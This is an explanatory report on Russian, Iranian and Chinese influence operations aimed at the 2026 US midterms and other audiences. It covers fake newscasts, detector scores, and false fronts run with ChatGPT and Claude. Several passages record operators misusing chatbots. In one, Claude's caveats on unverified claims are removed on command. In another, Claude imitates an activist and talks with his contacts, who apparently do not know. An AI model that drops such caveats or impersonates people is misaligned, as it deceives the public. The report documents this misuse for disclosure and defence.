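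Unlike most propagandists, who would rather avoid fact-checkers' notice, Overload tags them in its posts. YAC News says it does this to waste their time, which would fit the name. Tagging takes almost no effort, while checking a clip can take hours. To debunk one fake newscast in October, Lead Stories got a statement from the station's manager, ran the clip through a detector, and searched two news sites and the station's own website. The Insider reports that Overload's fake profiles produce dozens of posts a day. No fact-checker can check them all that thoroughly, and time spent on a clip that nobody watched can't be spent on one that is spreading. Asking a newsroom to verify a clip would waste its reporters' time in the same way.

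Reporting on a fake clip can also bring it a larger audience. According to Greenfield, MS NOW conceded that hardly anyone had seen the celebrity videos before it reported on them. Afterwards they became a national news story, and columnists who thought the story ridiculous described them too. Fact-checkers handle this risk in different ways. The Insider withheld its links, while Lead Stories linked to a fake newscast and printed its full script, which helps readers check the work but also repeats the false claims.

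The operation also impersonates the people who expose it. Recorded Future had warned in 2024 that news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers were at persistent risk of being impersonated. By 17 September 2026, according to Shalev, fake clips were circulating in which Brandy Zadrozny, the MS NOW reporter who had exposed the celebrity videos, appeared to retract her reporting. Shalev concludes that the operators expect to be caught and have decided that it does not matter. They may also have wanted to make viewers doubt Zadrozny's accurate report.

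### Two fake local newscasts

The celebrity clips use a news channel's logo to make someone else's words look more credible. Other fakes imitate whole news reports. NewsGuard found at least 906 of these between March 2023 and September 2026, using the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). The operators imitated Euronews most often, 82 times. They do not need to hack a broadcaster to put its logo and graphics on a smear that people would ignore from an anonymous account, and sometimes they also clone a reporter's voice.

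NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports in its full title that the tactic grew by 850 percent in the last year, to more than nine times as many fakes as before. Cheap synthetic voices are a likely cause, though closer monitoring would also raise the count. The 906 fakes came from three Kremlin-linked campaigns, not only Operation Overload.

The fake newscasts about Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson in late October used the names of local stations, Cleveland's Channel 19 and Maine's WABI-TV 5. Lead Stories tested both newscasts.

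| | Cleveland 19 clip about Brown | WABI clip about Jackson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest post on X that Lead Stories cites | 26 October | 28 October |
| Station's response | Says the claims are false, according to YAC News | Told Lead Stories that the video is fabricated |
| Matching news reports | None | None |
| Detector's score for AI-generated speech | 88.4%, on a nine-second sample | 99.1% |
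| Genuine broadcast behind the fake | Newscast of 21 October | Lead Stories did not identify one |

The best evidence that the Cleveland clip is fake is the broadcast it came from. Lead Stories found that the clip opens with real footage of the anchor Nichole Vrsansky from 21 October. In both versions she begins by saying that the station is learning more about a story. The real newscast goes on to an attack advertisement in the race for governor of Ohio, while in the fake an AI-generated voice goes on to the allegations against Brown. Both versions show the same time and temperature in the corner of the screen, which is enough to identify the fake without any software, because the station cannot have broadcast two different reports at the same moment.

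The strongest evidence that the WABI clip is fake is the station's denial. In denying it, the station's manager also told Lead Stories that the video "appears to use a synthetic voice". The station knows what it has broadcast, and its viewers could contradict a false denial.

The searches for matching reports are weaker evidence, because a true story can take a few hours to spread. But if four former staffers had accused a Senate candidate a week before an election, other outlets would have rushed to cover it. By the time Lead Stories published, the Cleveland clip was two days old and no established outlet had reported anything like it.

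Jackson beat Susan Collins, PBS reported. The clip may have affected the vote, but not enough for Collins to win.

### How far to trust a detector score

Lead Stories used Hive Moderation on both clips, as it had on the Talarico videos. Developers train such detectors on many examples of genuine and synthetic material, and the detectors then score a new clip by how closely it resembles the synthetic examples. A score of 99.1% would mean a 99.1% chance that the voice is artificial only if the developers had tested the detector on similar clips and found that 99.1% of those with that score were artificial.

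Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Susan Dell Dancing Was AI-Generated* (2026) gives a useful comparison because the video was known to be AI-generated. It first appeared on Instagram with that label, and an X account later reposted it with the claim that it was not AI-generated. Hive scored it 87.5%, while another tool, Sightengine, scored it as high as 99%. Both tools were right, but their scores for the same video differed, so small differences between scores mean little. The 88.4% score for the Cleveland voice is therefore not good evidence that it is less likely to be synthetic than the WABI voice. The nine-second sample also came from the start of the clip and may have included a few words in the anchor's real voice.

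One correct result does not show how often a detector wrongly flags genuine recordings. Suppose a tool catches 95% of synthetic voices and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If half the clips that a fact-checker tests are synthetic, 95% of the flags will be correct. If a social media company runs the same tool on every upload and only one clip in a hundred is synthetic, about 16% of the flags will be correct, because the tool will flag more genuine clips than synthetic ones. Fact-checkers are closer to the first situation, since they test clips that already look suspicious.

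A low score can mislead as well. Hive's score of 12.3% for the picture in the WABI clip was probably correct, but someone who tested only the picture might have thought the report was genuine. Detectors look for signs of AI generation, and a false report can contain hardly any. An AI voice can also read a true script. A high score is a good reason to look for the original recording or call the station, and it adds some support to what those checks find, but it should not by itself decide whether a report is genuine.

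### Which operation made the newscasts

Both newscasts look like Overload's work, but no one has publicly attributed either to Overload. NewsGuard attributed the Cleveland clip to Storm-1516 based on the video's format and the pattern of its amplification, evidence that Lead Stories notes is circumstantial. The Gnida Project, an anonymous research group, had already named Storm-1516 in a post on X the day the clip appeared.

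MPR News reported Linvill's evidence that the same accounts had shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. That is stronger evidence of who made the clip than its format is, because if three campaigns all put out fake reports under real outlets' names, an outlet's logo does little to show which campaign was responsible. The only attribution for the WABI clip is still a weak one from YAC News, also to Storm-1516. Lead Stories mentions the Cleveland clip at the end of its article about WABI, but only as another fabricated news report.

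### Many cheap clips or a few staged ones

Overload usually makes low-effort clips in bulk and loses little when one fails. Storm-1516 has tended to put more effort into each fake and, by VIGINUM's count, has run fewer than four operations a month.

Oremus and Jiménez reported on an analysis of 135 of Overload's posts. Of these, 134 drew little attention, and their likes and shares came mostly from a network of bots. The other was a fake news video with false claims about the US Agency for International Development, which reached level 5 of the Breakout Scale when Elon Musk reposted it on X. Experts told them that whoever was paying for the campaign probably considered it a success because of this one video, since AI had made the other 134 posts so cheap.

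If each of the 16 celebrity clips had the same one-in-135 chance of spreading widely, the probability that at least one would do so was only about 11%. Their failure is therefore unsurprising given Overload's record, and it gives the operators little reason to stop. The estimate is rough because it is based on a single success in 135 attempts, and that success depended on one man with an enormous following. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,000 to one in 25.

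Storm-1516's staged videos do better by this measure. The Talarico accusation got more than a million views, though some of those may also have come from bots. If the Cleveland clip is correctly attributed to Storm-1516, the group is making low-effort fakes too, and it posted that one only five days after the genuine broadcast.

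## Russian false fronts run with ChatGPT and Claude

The celebrity clips and fake newscasts were meant for American voters. Between August and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic exposed several Russian operations that had used ChatGPT or Claude to reach other audiences, mainly in Latin America, Europe and Africa. Neither company reported that the operators had worked on a midterm race, but US officials and researchers cited such campaigns as a sign of what Russia could try in the United States. Most operators worked through a false front, an apparently independent organisation or journalist that an influence operation secretly controls.

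### Dark Clark's research center

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Users in Iran ran one group and invented journalists to place articles about the war with the United States. The other group was Russian, and OpenAI named its operation Dark Clark after "Mia Clark", a person the operators had made up.

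*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) lists Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru among the countries the operation targeted. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), much of the operation's work seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

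The operators used the Clark persona to run the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. In Clark's name, the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and told them what to work on. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research, and concluded that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

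It is unclear what Russia gained from honest articles about the Indian diaspora. The center may have been building a reputation so that it could later publish less honest material. Interviews with experts also produce contacts. Real employees made the center harder to expose than a website with invented staff, because anyone who called one of them would have reached a sincere researcher. The method is older than chatbots. OpenAI compared the center to a 2020 operation in which Russians linked to the Internet Research Agency posed as an independent news outlet, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

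### The fake order to schools in Lima

OpenAI rated Dark Clark at level 5 of the Breakout Scale, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. OpenAI based the rating on one campaign in Peru.

The operators said that in May 2026 they emailed schools from an address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Nationalists admire Bandera for leading a drive for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators reported that some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.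 NPR reports that OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had found because a political figure had responded in public.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the operators' word. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place, and OpenAI confirmed that the press stories existed. It is harder to check whether the email led to the event. OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for things they had nothing to do with, and it warned readers not to take their claims of impact at face value. It evidently believed their claim about Peru. But if the school had planned its event without the email, the operators would only have been taking credit for someone else's work, and level 5 would be too high.

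The scale also puts very different successes on the same level. Elon Musk's repost of an Overload video was level 5 too, though his audience is vastly larger than that of a Polish politician who commented on a school in Lima.

A single phone call exposed the Talarico videos, but the Peruvian campaign would have been harder to expose that way. A reporter who called the school in Lima would have heard, correctly, that the event had happened. The lie was about who had asked for the event, and the teachers did not know who really had.

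### What the operators asked ChatGPT to write

The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. They also used it to translate and edit documents. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material.

The operators produced some fakes with ChatGPT, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of these circulated online, and that at least some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them. OpenAI told NPR, in effect, that fakes were a minority of the operators' work with ChatGPT. But OpenAI could judge only the work done on its own service, so the operators may have made more fakes with other tools.

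Operators who have to justify a budget have good reason to exaggerate their results, and a chatbot can turn a week of little work into a professional-looking report. The reports are therefore poor evidence of what the campaigns achieved, though much better evidence of what the operators had been doing. They also led OpenAI to campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia. Linvill told NPR that the "Russian underlings" had wanted to do less work, like many people who use AI, and that the shortcut had helped get them caught.

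OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier. In Dark Clark, for example, people had to invent Clark, recruit the researchers and work out that an obscure event at a Peruvian school could cause a quarrel in Poland. OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It found that operations that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts.

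### The possible link to Prigozhin's successors

OpenAI found possible connections between Dark Clark and Politology, a network also called La Compania, but did not attribute Dark Clark to a particular organisation. Politology reportedly took over influence work from Yevgeny Prigozhin and his mercenary company, the Wagner Group.

The evidence comes from the operators' own prompts and reports. Lautman writes that they claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires, both of which investigators had already linked to Politology. They also asked ChatGPT repeatedly about Politology and Wagner. They may have worked for Politology and wanted to know what outsiders had learned about it. It is almost as plausible that they were rivals who passed off Politology's work as their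 own, since they are known to have exaggerated. OpenAI could not tell whether one organisation was behind both.

If Dark Clark is linked to Politology, it is probably also linked to Russian intelligence. In February 2026 Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, published leaked documents indicating that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had taken over Politology. The investigation identified more than 60 Russian operatives, who recruited journalists, paid local media to run stories and worked with political figures in Africa and Latin America. In July the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. The invoices concerned the Central African Republic, and the group did not connect them to Dark Clark.

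Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has stronger evidence of Politology using a chatbot. After a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. It concluded that the user was Politology's local media coordinator. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French material to a radio station that Wagner had created and funded but that posed as an ordinary local broadcaster. The station aired the material daily. Anthropic rated the operation at level 4.

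Much of Claude's work here was also administrative. The coordinator had it draw up employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score staff articles against political criteria, and recommend which employees to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the coordinator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The coordinator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them, but Claude refused.

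### The International Burke Institute

Six weeks before the Dark Clark report, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around the International Burke Institute, a much less convincing think tank. The institute called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the ChatGPT users who promoted it very likely worked from Russia, using VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on Russian users.

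The institute filled its website, registered in February 2025, largely with other people's research. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles linked to the site's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Some carried the wrong author's name. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington and had three authors, including Kate Hooper. The Burke site credited it to Kate Howell and showed a photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI suspects that the site mixed up authors to hide where the articles came from, but this error may have been accidental.

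The site also listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site also listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied the institute's claim that they were partners. The institute put out a heated, unsigned statement against Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings. The statement did not address UNICEF's denial.

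The institute's own work was a "sovereignty index", which purported to measure how independent each country was. According to OpenAI, the index cast Russia in a favourable light, and the accompanying country reports attacked France, Germany and the European Union. One report gave the United States the highest sovereignty score in the world but accused Trump of giving some of that autonomy away on a visit to Beijing. An index is useful to propagandists because a writer who would never quote a Russian official might quote a ranking from an institute in Israel.

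The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts that advertised the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies to Substack users that typically asked them to follow the institute's channel. ChatGPT did not write the articles or the country reports. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, wanted most of the posts in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue to where they came from. A mistake on the website shows why they needed the help. One article refers to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", an alliance of parties that Germans call the traffic-light coalition. A machine translator had probably left *svetofor*, the Russian word for traffic light, unchanged.

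Brandt's article describes an operation that used ChatGPT "to build a credible-looking research institute", but OpenAI says the operators built the institute by copying and used ChatGPT to promote it. They may have made wider use of AI through other tools. Meta, which took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram, said the operators had also tried to plant fake papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Brandt reports that the campaign often used AI-generated personas, profile photos and videos of people speaking to camera.

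Few people saw the posts, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The operators also ran a group of Telegram channels with more followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of level 3. The company could not work out the role of a handful of people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute at conferences.

### Claude in Russian state newsrooms

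The Russian state outlets Sputnik, RT and RIA Novosti already have audiences, so they do not need a fake institute to reach readers. Anthropic's report, released on 10 September 2026 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, includes a case in which Anthropic removed four accounts whose users were supplying these outlets with copy written with Claude. Anthropic had high confidence in the connection.

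One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, had Claude turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polls and opposition social media posts into articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, and other Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated them. A reader who checked one outlet against another might have mistaken the repetition for independent confirmation.

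The same person spread fabricated and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic says the user "amplified" the claims, which suggests that they were already circulating and that Claude rewrote them. In one case involving Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

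Two of the other users did similar work for other audiences. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American readers and also supplied a Telegram channel that posed as an independent local commentator. An employee of a state outlet used Claude to write tickers, captions and voiceover scripts for live television from material by newswires, the SVR and the Russian defence ministry. At least one script went on air.

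Claude let one employee do the work of several, but Anthropic could not say how much of the outlets' output came from it. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. The broadcast script presumably reached many more people, because RT, a Russian state broadcaster, already had viewers.

Three and a half weeks before Moldova's election, Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025) described several Russian operations that were portraying Sandu and the ruling party as corrupt. It found limited evidence that they had meaningfully influenced voters' behaviour.

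### From foreign campaigns to the midterms

Researcher Leah Siskind told Drozdiak that there was evidence of this strategy in Europe and asked, "Why wouldn't they be doing the same in the US?"

One of the Burke operators used ChatGPT to make a profile picture for "American Observer", a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet, and repeatedly asked for summaries of its activity in Russian. The channel's description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", garbled English that may have made it less convincing to Americans. In 2024, KQED reported that OpenAI had banned a Russian network that used its tools to write Telegram comments about politics in both the United States and Moldova.

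Non-Russian operators have also used this method to target Americans. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with nearly 9,000 articles, and that the United States was one of its four main targets. The sites attracted little observable engagement.

Much of the work in Latin America and Europe also served Russia's aim in the midterms, which is to weaken support for Ukraine. Russia's video operations have already run on both sides of the Atlantic.

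The weak point in Siskind's argument is that "they" covers several Russian organisations, which seem to have different territories. The leaked documents place Politology in Africa and Latin America. The Sputnik and RT staff wrote for their own outlets' audiences. Storm-1516 and Overload do attack American candidates, but the published research on their use of AI in the midterms covers faked voices and faces, not planning with a chatbot. We can therefore infer little about what one organisation was doing in Texas from evidence that another used ChatGPT in Peru.

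The Russians mostly used the models for reports, advertising, translation and editing, while some of the Iranian users in Anthropic's report drew up campaign plans with Claude. If Russian operators used them the same way in the United States, the most likely result would be better English and tidier reports, which voters would hardly notice.

False fronts are also poorly suited to influencing a particular election. Eighteen months after the Burke site was registered, its official accounts still had few subscribers. An operator who wants to damage a Senate candidate two weeks before a vote would do better to copy Storm-1516's staged videos, which can spread within a day. Fronts are better suited to slow campaigns on broad issues such as Ukraine, and such a campaign could affect American politics without mentioning a candidate.

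These cases include no direct evidence that Russian operators used ChatGPT or Claude to target the midterms, such as a banned Russian account whose prompts concern a 2026 congressional race. That is only weak evidence that no such account existed, because OpenAI and Anthropic can watch only their own services, and an operator can run a freely downloadable model on a private computer. Disclosure is also slow. Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, at least two months after Moldova voted, and the public learned of the claims about Sandu almost a year after the election. On that timetable, a similar case from the midterms might not become public until autumn 2027.

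## Iran's invented journalists

The OpenAI report that exposed Dark Clark also covered a group of ChatGPT users in Iran. They invented seven Western journalists and got nearly 100 articles into real publications under those names. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. OpenAI called the operation Bogus Bylines. Little of it concerned the midterms directly.

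### Seven freelance writers

The operators called their writers Alice Johnson, Ericka Feusier, Ervin B. Hoskins, Jenny Williams, Michael Harrison, Noah Lamington and Sophia Gonzalez. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that most of them posed as American freelancers or commentators interested in foreign affairs and human rights, while Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand. The operators had ChatGPT write Harrison's professional biography and set up profiles for him on Medium, X and Facebook. Hoskins had accounts on four social networks. OpenAI's verification tool identified his portrait as made with the company's own software, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the Washington Post's reporting.

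An editor who looked up one of these writers would have found a biography, several matching profiles and some earlier articles. Every article an outlet accepted made the next pitch more believable.

The profiles also contained the best clue that Hoskins was not really an American freelancer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's public information on the Hoskins account placed it in Iran, and that X's showed a connection through an Android app from West Asia. Meta removed the Instagram account in August, but a Florida newspaper still ran a Hoskins column in September.

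### From a draft to a Florida weekly

The operators connected to ChatGPT through VPNs and typed their instructions in Persian. They usually started with an English draft. It is unclear who wrote the drafts. Antoniuk and Mina describe ChatGPT as improving articles that already existed, but InternetUA calls the articles AI-generated. Both descriptions could be right if the operators wrote their drafts with a different chatbot, whose use OpenAI could not have seen.

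They then asked ChatGPT to check the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes and, once the operators had approved them, wrote a covering email to the editor. People still chose the subjects and outlets, but ChatGPT probably saved them the most work by adapting one article for several editors, which is tedious, especially in a second language.

The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in Gulf County, Florida (population about 15,000), ran the Hoskins column, which warned that Americans would go on paying for the war after the fighting ended. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, received the column from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had been sending him articles for years. He told the Post that he did not normally run PeaceVoice's columns because his part of Florida is very Republican, but that this one was thought-provoking and did not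 attack Trump harshly. He trusted PeaceVoice and saw no need to check who Hoskins was.

PeaceVoice said that it had not known either. Once the operators had deceived PeaceVoice, its reputation helped get the column into the Star, which they may never have heard of. The column's moderate tone also helped, since Adlerstein would probably have turned down an angrier one.

The Hoskins pieces on Daily Kos, a liberal American site, appeared in a community section where users publish without prior review by staff. Middle East Monitor, which supports the Palestinian cause, published at least 21 articles under four of the seven names, about a fifth of all the articles OpenAI found. Both outlets told the Post that they had removed the articles and were reviewing their procedures.

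PeaceVoice responded by tightening its ban on AI-written submissions. That could make such pitches harder to prepare, but a column that someone in Iran wrote without AI would have deceived readers about its author just as much. As Mina points out, the arguments in these articles were not necessarily false. The operators hid who was making them. A video call with each new contributor would address that deception more directly.

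The total of nearly 100 articles includes republished copies, so the operators wrote fewer than that. OpenAI counted roughly a dozen outlets, while InternetUA gives at least 20, perhaps because it counted republication differently. The first article appeared in July 2025, and articles became more frequent in March 2026, after the war began. The latest appeared in October 2026, although OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Editors may have had some of the late articles since the summer, and the operators may also have switched to another chatbot.

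### Columns and comments

The operators also used the same ChatGPT accounts to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which they posted within minutes of one another. The comments portrayed Iran as a victim standing up to an aggressive United States and Israel as an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). Many were not meant for Americans. Iran Journal reports more than two dozen series of hostile replies in Persian to Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain.

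Hardly anyone reacted to the comments. Most got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. But the operators had ChatGPT help prepare internal reports that made the work look successful. The reports counted views of the posts that the operators had commented on, which OpenAI called misleading. A comment that nobody read could count as a success if it was under a popular post.

The reports may have been for a client. OpenAI thought the activity resembled that of a commercial firm running influence campaigns for hire, but it could not identify the firm or who was paying. There is good evidence that the operators were in Iran. The name Michael Harrison had also come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* (12 October) goes further than OpenAI did, attributing the operation simply to "Iran". The Iranian government is the obvious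 suspect, but OpenAI did not show that it was the client.

OpenAI rated the articles at level 4 of the Breakout Scale and the comments at level 2. The same people made both with the same chatbot, on largely the same subject, so the gap probably comes mostly from where the material appeared. A comment from a new account is one of many under somebody else's post, and the account has almost no followers. Publications already have readers, and they have reasons to promote what they print. One outlet that carried the articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. Readers of a publication also tend to assume that an editor knows who the author is.

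Those follower counts are an upper limit on how many people the outlet could easily reach, since most followers of a page never see any given post. The false videos about Talarico scored only a 2, but they may well have been shown to more people than any of these columns. Level 4 is meant for material that mainstream news outlets repeat, and OpenAI described these outlets as small to medium, with a focus on international affairs and the Middle East. A rating of 4 is defensible, but the columns belong at the lower end of that level.

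The technique did not need AI. OpenAI compared the seven writers to "Alice Donovan", an invented journalist from a Russian influence campaign in 2017.

### Iranian institutions that used Claude

Anthropic could say much more about who was behind the Iranian propaganda work it found. Anthropic removed three accounts and tied each to a named state institution:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry and works through Iran's cultural attachés abroad
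- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in the city of Mashhad
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization

The users used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but they told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Anthropic checked these details against public sources.

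They mostly asked Claude for help with planning. Claude wrote operating manuals, designed sets of personas, built databases of targets and worked out when accounts should amplify a message. It also turned Iranian government intelligence bulletins into propaganda in six of a planned 20 languages, including English and Spanish. The user at the culture organisation wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". Bogus Bylines worked on the same principle, though neither company reported a link between the operations.

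During the war, the Bina user's campaign attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including the RAND Corporation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Inventing a finding from a real institute is easier than inventing an institute, but the finding is also easier to disprove because the institute can deny it.

Anthropic rated the work at level 3. It saw the material on several platforms but describes the distribution inside Iran in most detail. The Mashhad group ran paid campaigns across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, shared the content on Eitaa, a domestic messaging service. Some of the content attacked the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. Americans do not use Eitaa, and Anthropic does not mention US elections in its account of the case.

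Anthropic's report also describes an operation that it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government. Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist, copied his style and held political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude.

Other Iranian users had aims unrelated to persuasion. One unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

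### The war and the midterms

The articles in Bogus Bylines were mainly about the war, and often about what it was costing Americans. The Jerusalem Post also found a Lamington article about a revolt against Benjamin Netanyahu in Israel's parliament, and pieces by "Feusier" on insecurity in Iraq and American unemployment. US domestic politics made up a smaller share of the comments, though the newspaper gives no percentage. None of the articles it cited was about a congressional race.

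Writing against a war can still affect an election. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* examined the spread of Iranian narratives on Bluesky and found 19 core accounts deeply embedded in 15 of the network's communities. It describes Iran's aim as eroding support for the conflict by making it more politically damaging. For elected politicians, that damage includes lost votes. If readers blamed Trump for the war, a column about its toll could hurt Republican candidates without naming any of them.

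The operation made things harder for the many Americans who opposed the war for their own reasons. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, told the Post that members of his site already accused one another of being bots just for disagreeing, and that an operation like this made it worse.

Bloomberg's single unnamed source had described a different Iranian aim, to undermine faith in the US electoral system as a whole. A column about the cost of a war doesn't give readers a reason to distrust the vote count. A false story about ballots or voting machines that investigators had traced to Iran would be good public evidence for the claim, but neither Bogus Bylines nor the three Claude accounts provide anything like it. X's October statement about fake accounts comes closer, but it did not single out Iran's activity, and attacking candidates is different from attacking the electoral system.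 The intelligence agencies may have better evidence in intercepted messages that no company can see.

Iran's record makes some interest in the midterms likely. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write about the American and British elections. The operators, whom Microsoft had named Storm-2035, put long articles on five websites and short comments in English and Spanish on X, where they ran more than a dozen fake personas. OpenAI banned the accounts in August 2024. Its *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) covers five more accounts, which had written a small number of posts and articles for Storm-2035 and another known Iranian operation. By June 2025 Storm-2035 was again producing batches of comments, this time about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). The X accounts that posted them claimed to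 belong to residents of those countries. OpenAI considered the link to Iran likely.

In Iran's best-known operation of 2024, hackers broke into Trump's campaign, stole internal documents and offered them to American journalists. The Justice Department charged three men that September and said they worked for the Revolutionary Guards. Several large news organisations that received the documents declined to publish them, partly because they suspected where the material had come from. The hackers needed editors as much as Bogus Bylines did, but editors are more likely to question a stolen file from an anonymous sender than an opinion column from a familiar supplier.

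The hack was also an attempt to damage one candidate. It is good evidence that Iran was willing to meddle in American politics, but weaker evidence that its aim in 2026 was to discredit the electoral system.

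## China's fake American accounts

On 30 October 2026, four days before the election, Graphika reported that accounts linked to China were posing as American voters on X. Graphika's *The #Americans* ties them to Spamouflage, a long-running network of inauthentic accounts that some analysts call Dragonbridge. This is the most detailed public evidence that a Chinese operation discussed the midterms, but it covers very few accounts.

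Graphika described three sets of activity on X, each built around one account with a following of its own.

| Account | Followers | Background | What it posted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpeedySMM | 13,700 | Replaced a removed account that Graphika had linked to Spamouflage | Attacks on Democratic leaders during the government shutdown of October 2025, criticism of immigration policy |
| Josiah Taylor | 14,700 | Promoted by four accounts that had earlier done typical Spamouflage work | Posts in the voice of a conservative American |
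| Coolture | More than 200,000 | A Philippine culture account, dormant from 2022 to 2024 | Posts for and against Trump, support for the American Communist Party |

With Taylor's four promoters, that makes seven accounts, plus an unstated number that promoted Coolture. The Japan Times (2024) reported that Spamouflage as a whole had been active since at least 2017 and had used thousands of accounts on more than 50 websites, forums and social media platforms.

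All three sets of accounts questioned the integrity of elections and the legitimacy of American democracy, but they did not agree on whom Americans should vote for. One of the accounts promoting Taylor, which now sounded like a supporter of Trump's MAGA movement, had previously posted mostly about the war in Gaza. This pattern fits an operation trying to make Americans distrust their political system better than one trying to elect a particular candidate.

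Graphika linked the accounts to Spamouflage mainly through their past activity. In two of the three sets, accounts had previously engaged with pro-China accounts and attacked two frequent Spamouflage targets, the exiled businessman Guo Wengui and the Falun Gong spiritual movement. All three sets also contained full-width punctuation, the wide commas and full stops that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. This is weak evidence by itself, because many Chinese Americans use such keyboards, but it is stronger for an account that claims to be a conservative called Josiah Taylor and was promoted by accounts that used to attack Falun Gong.

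Unlike the other accounts, Coolture seems to have begun as a genuine one. Graphika could not determine whether someone hijacked it or its owner sold it or lost control of it in some other way. Buying or stealing an account like this gives an operator a large following at once, but Coolture's followers presumably came for posts about Philippine culture, and many may be unable to vote in the United States.

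### How much AI Graphika found

Graphika reported one clear use of AI, a generated video that one account used to criticise the democratic process. It did not report that the operators used a chatbot to write their posts. They may have, since short AI-written posts are hard to recognise, but the stray punctuation suggests that people typed at least some of the posts.

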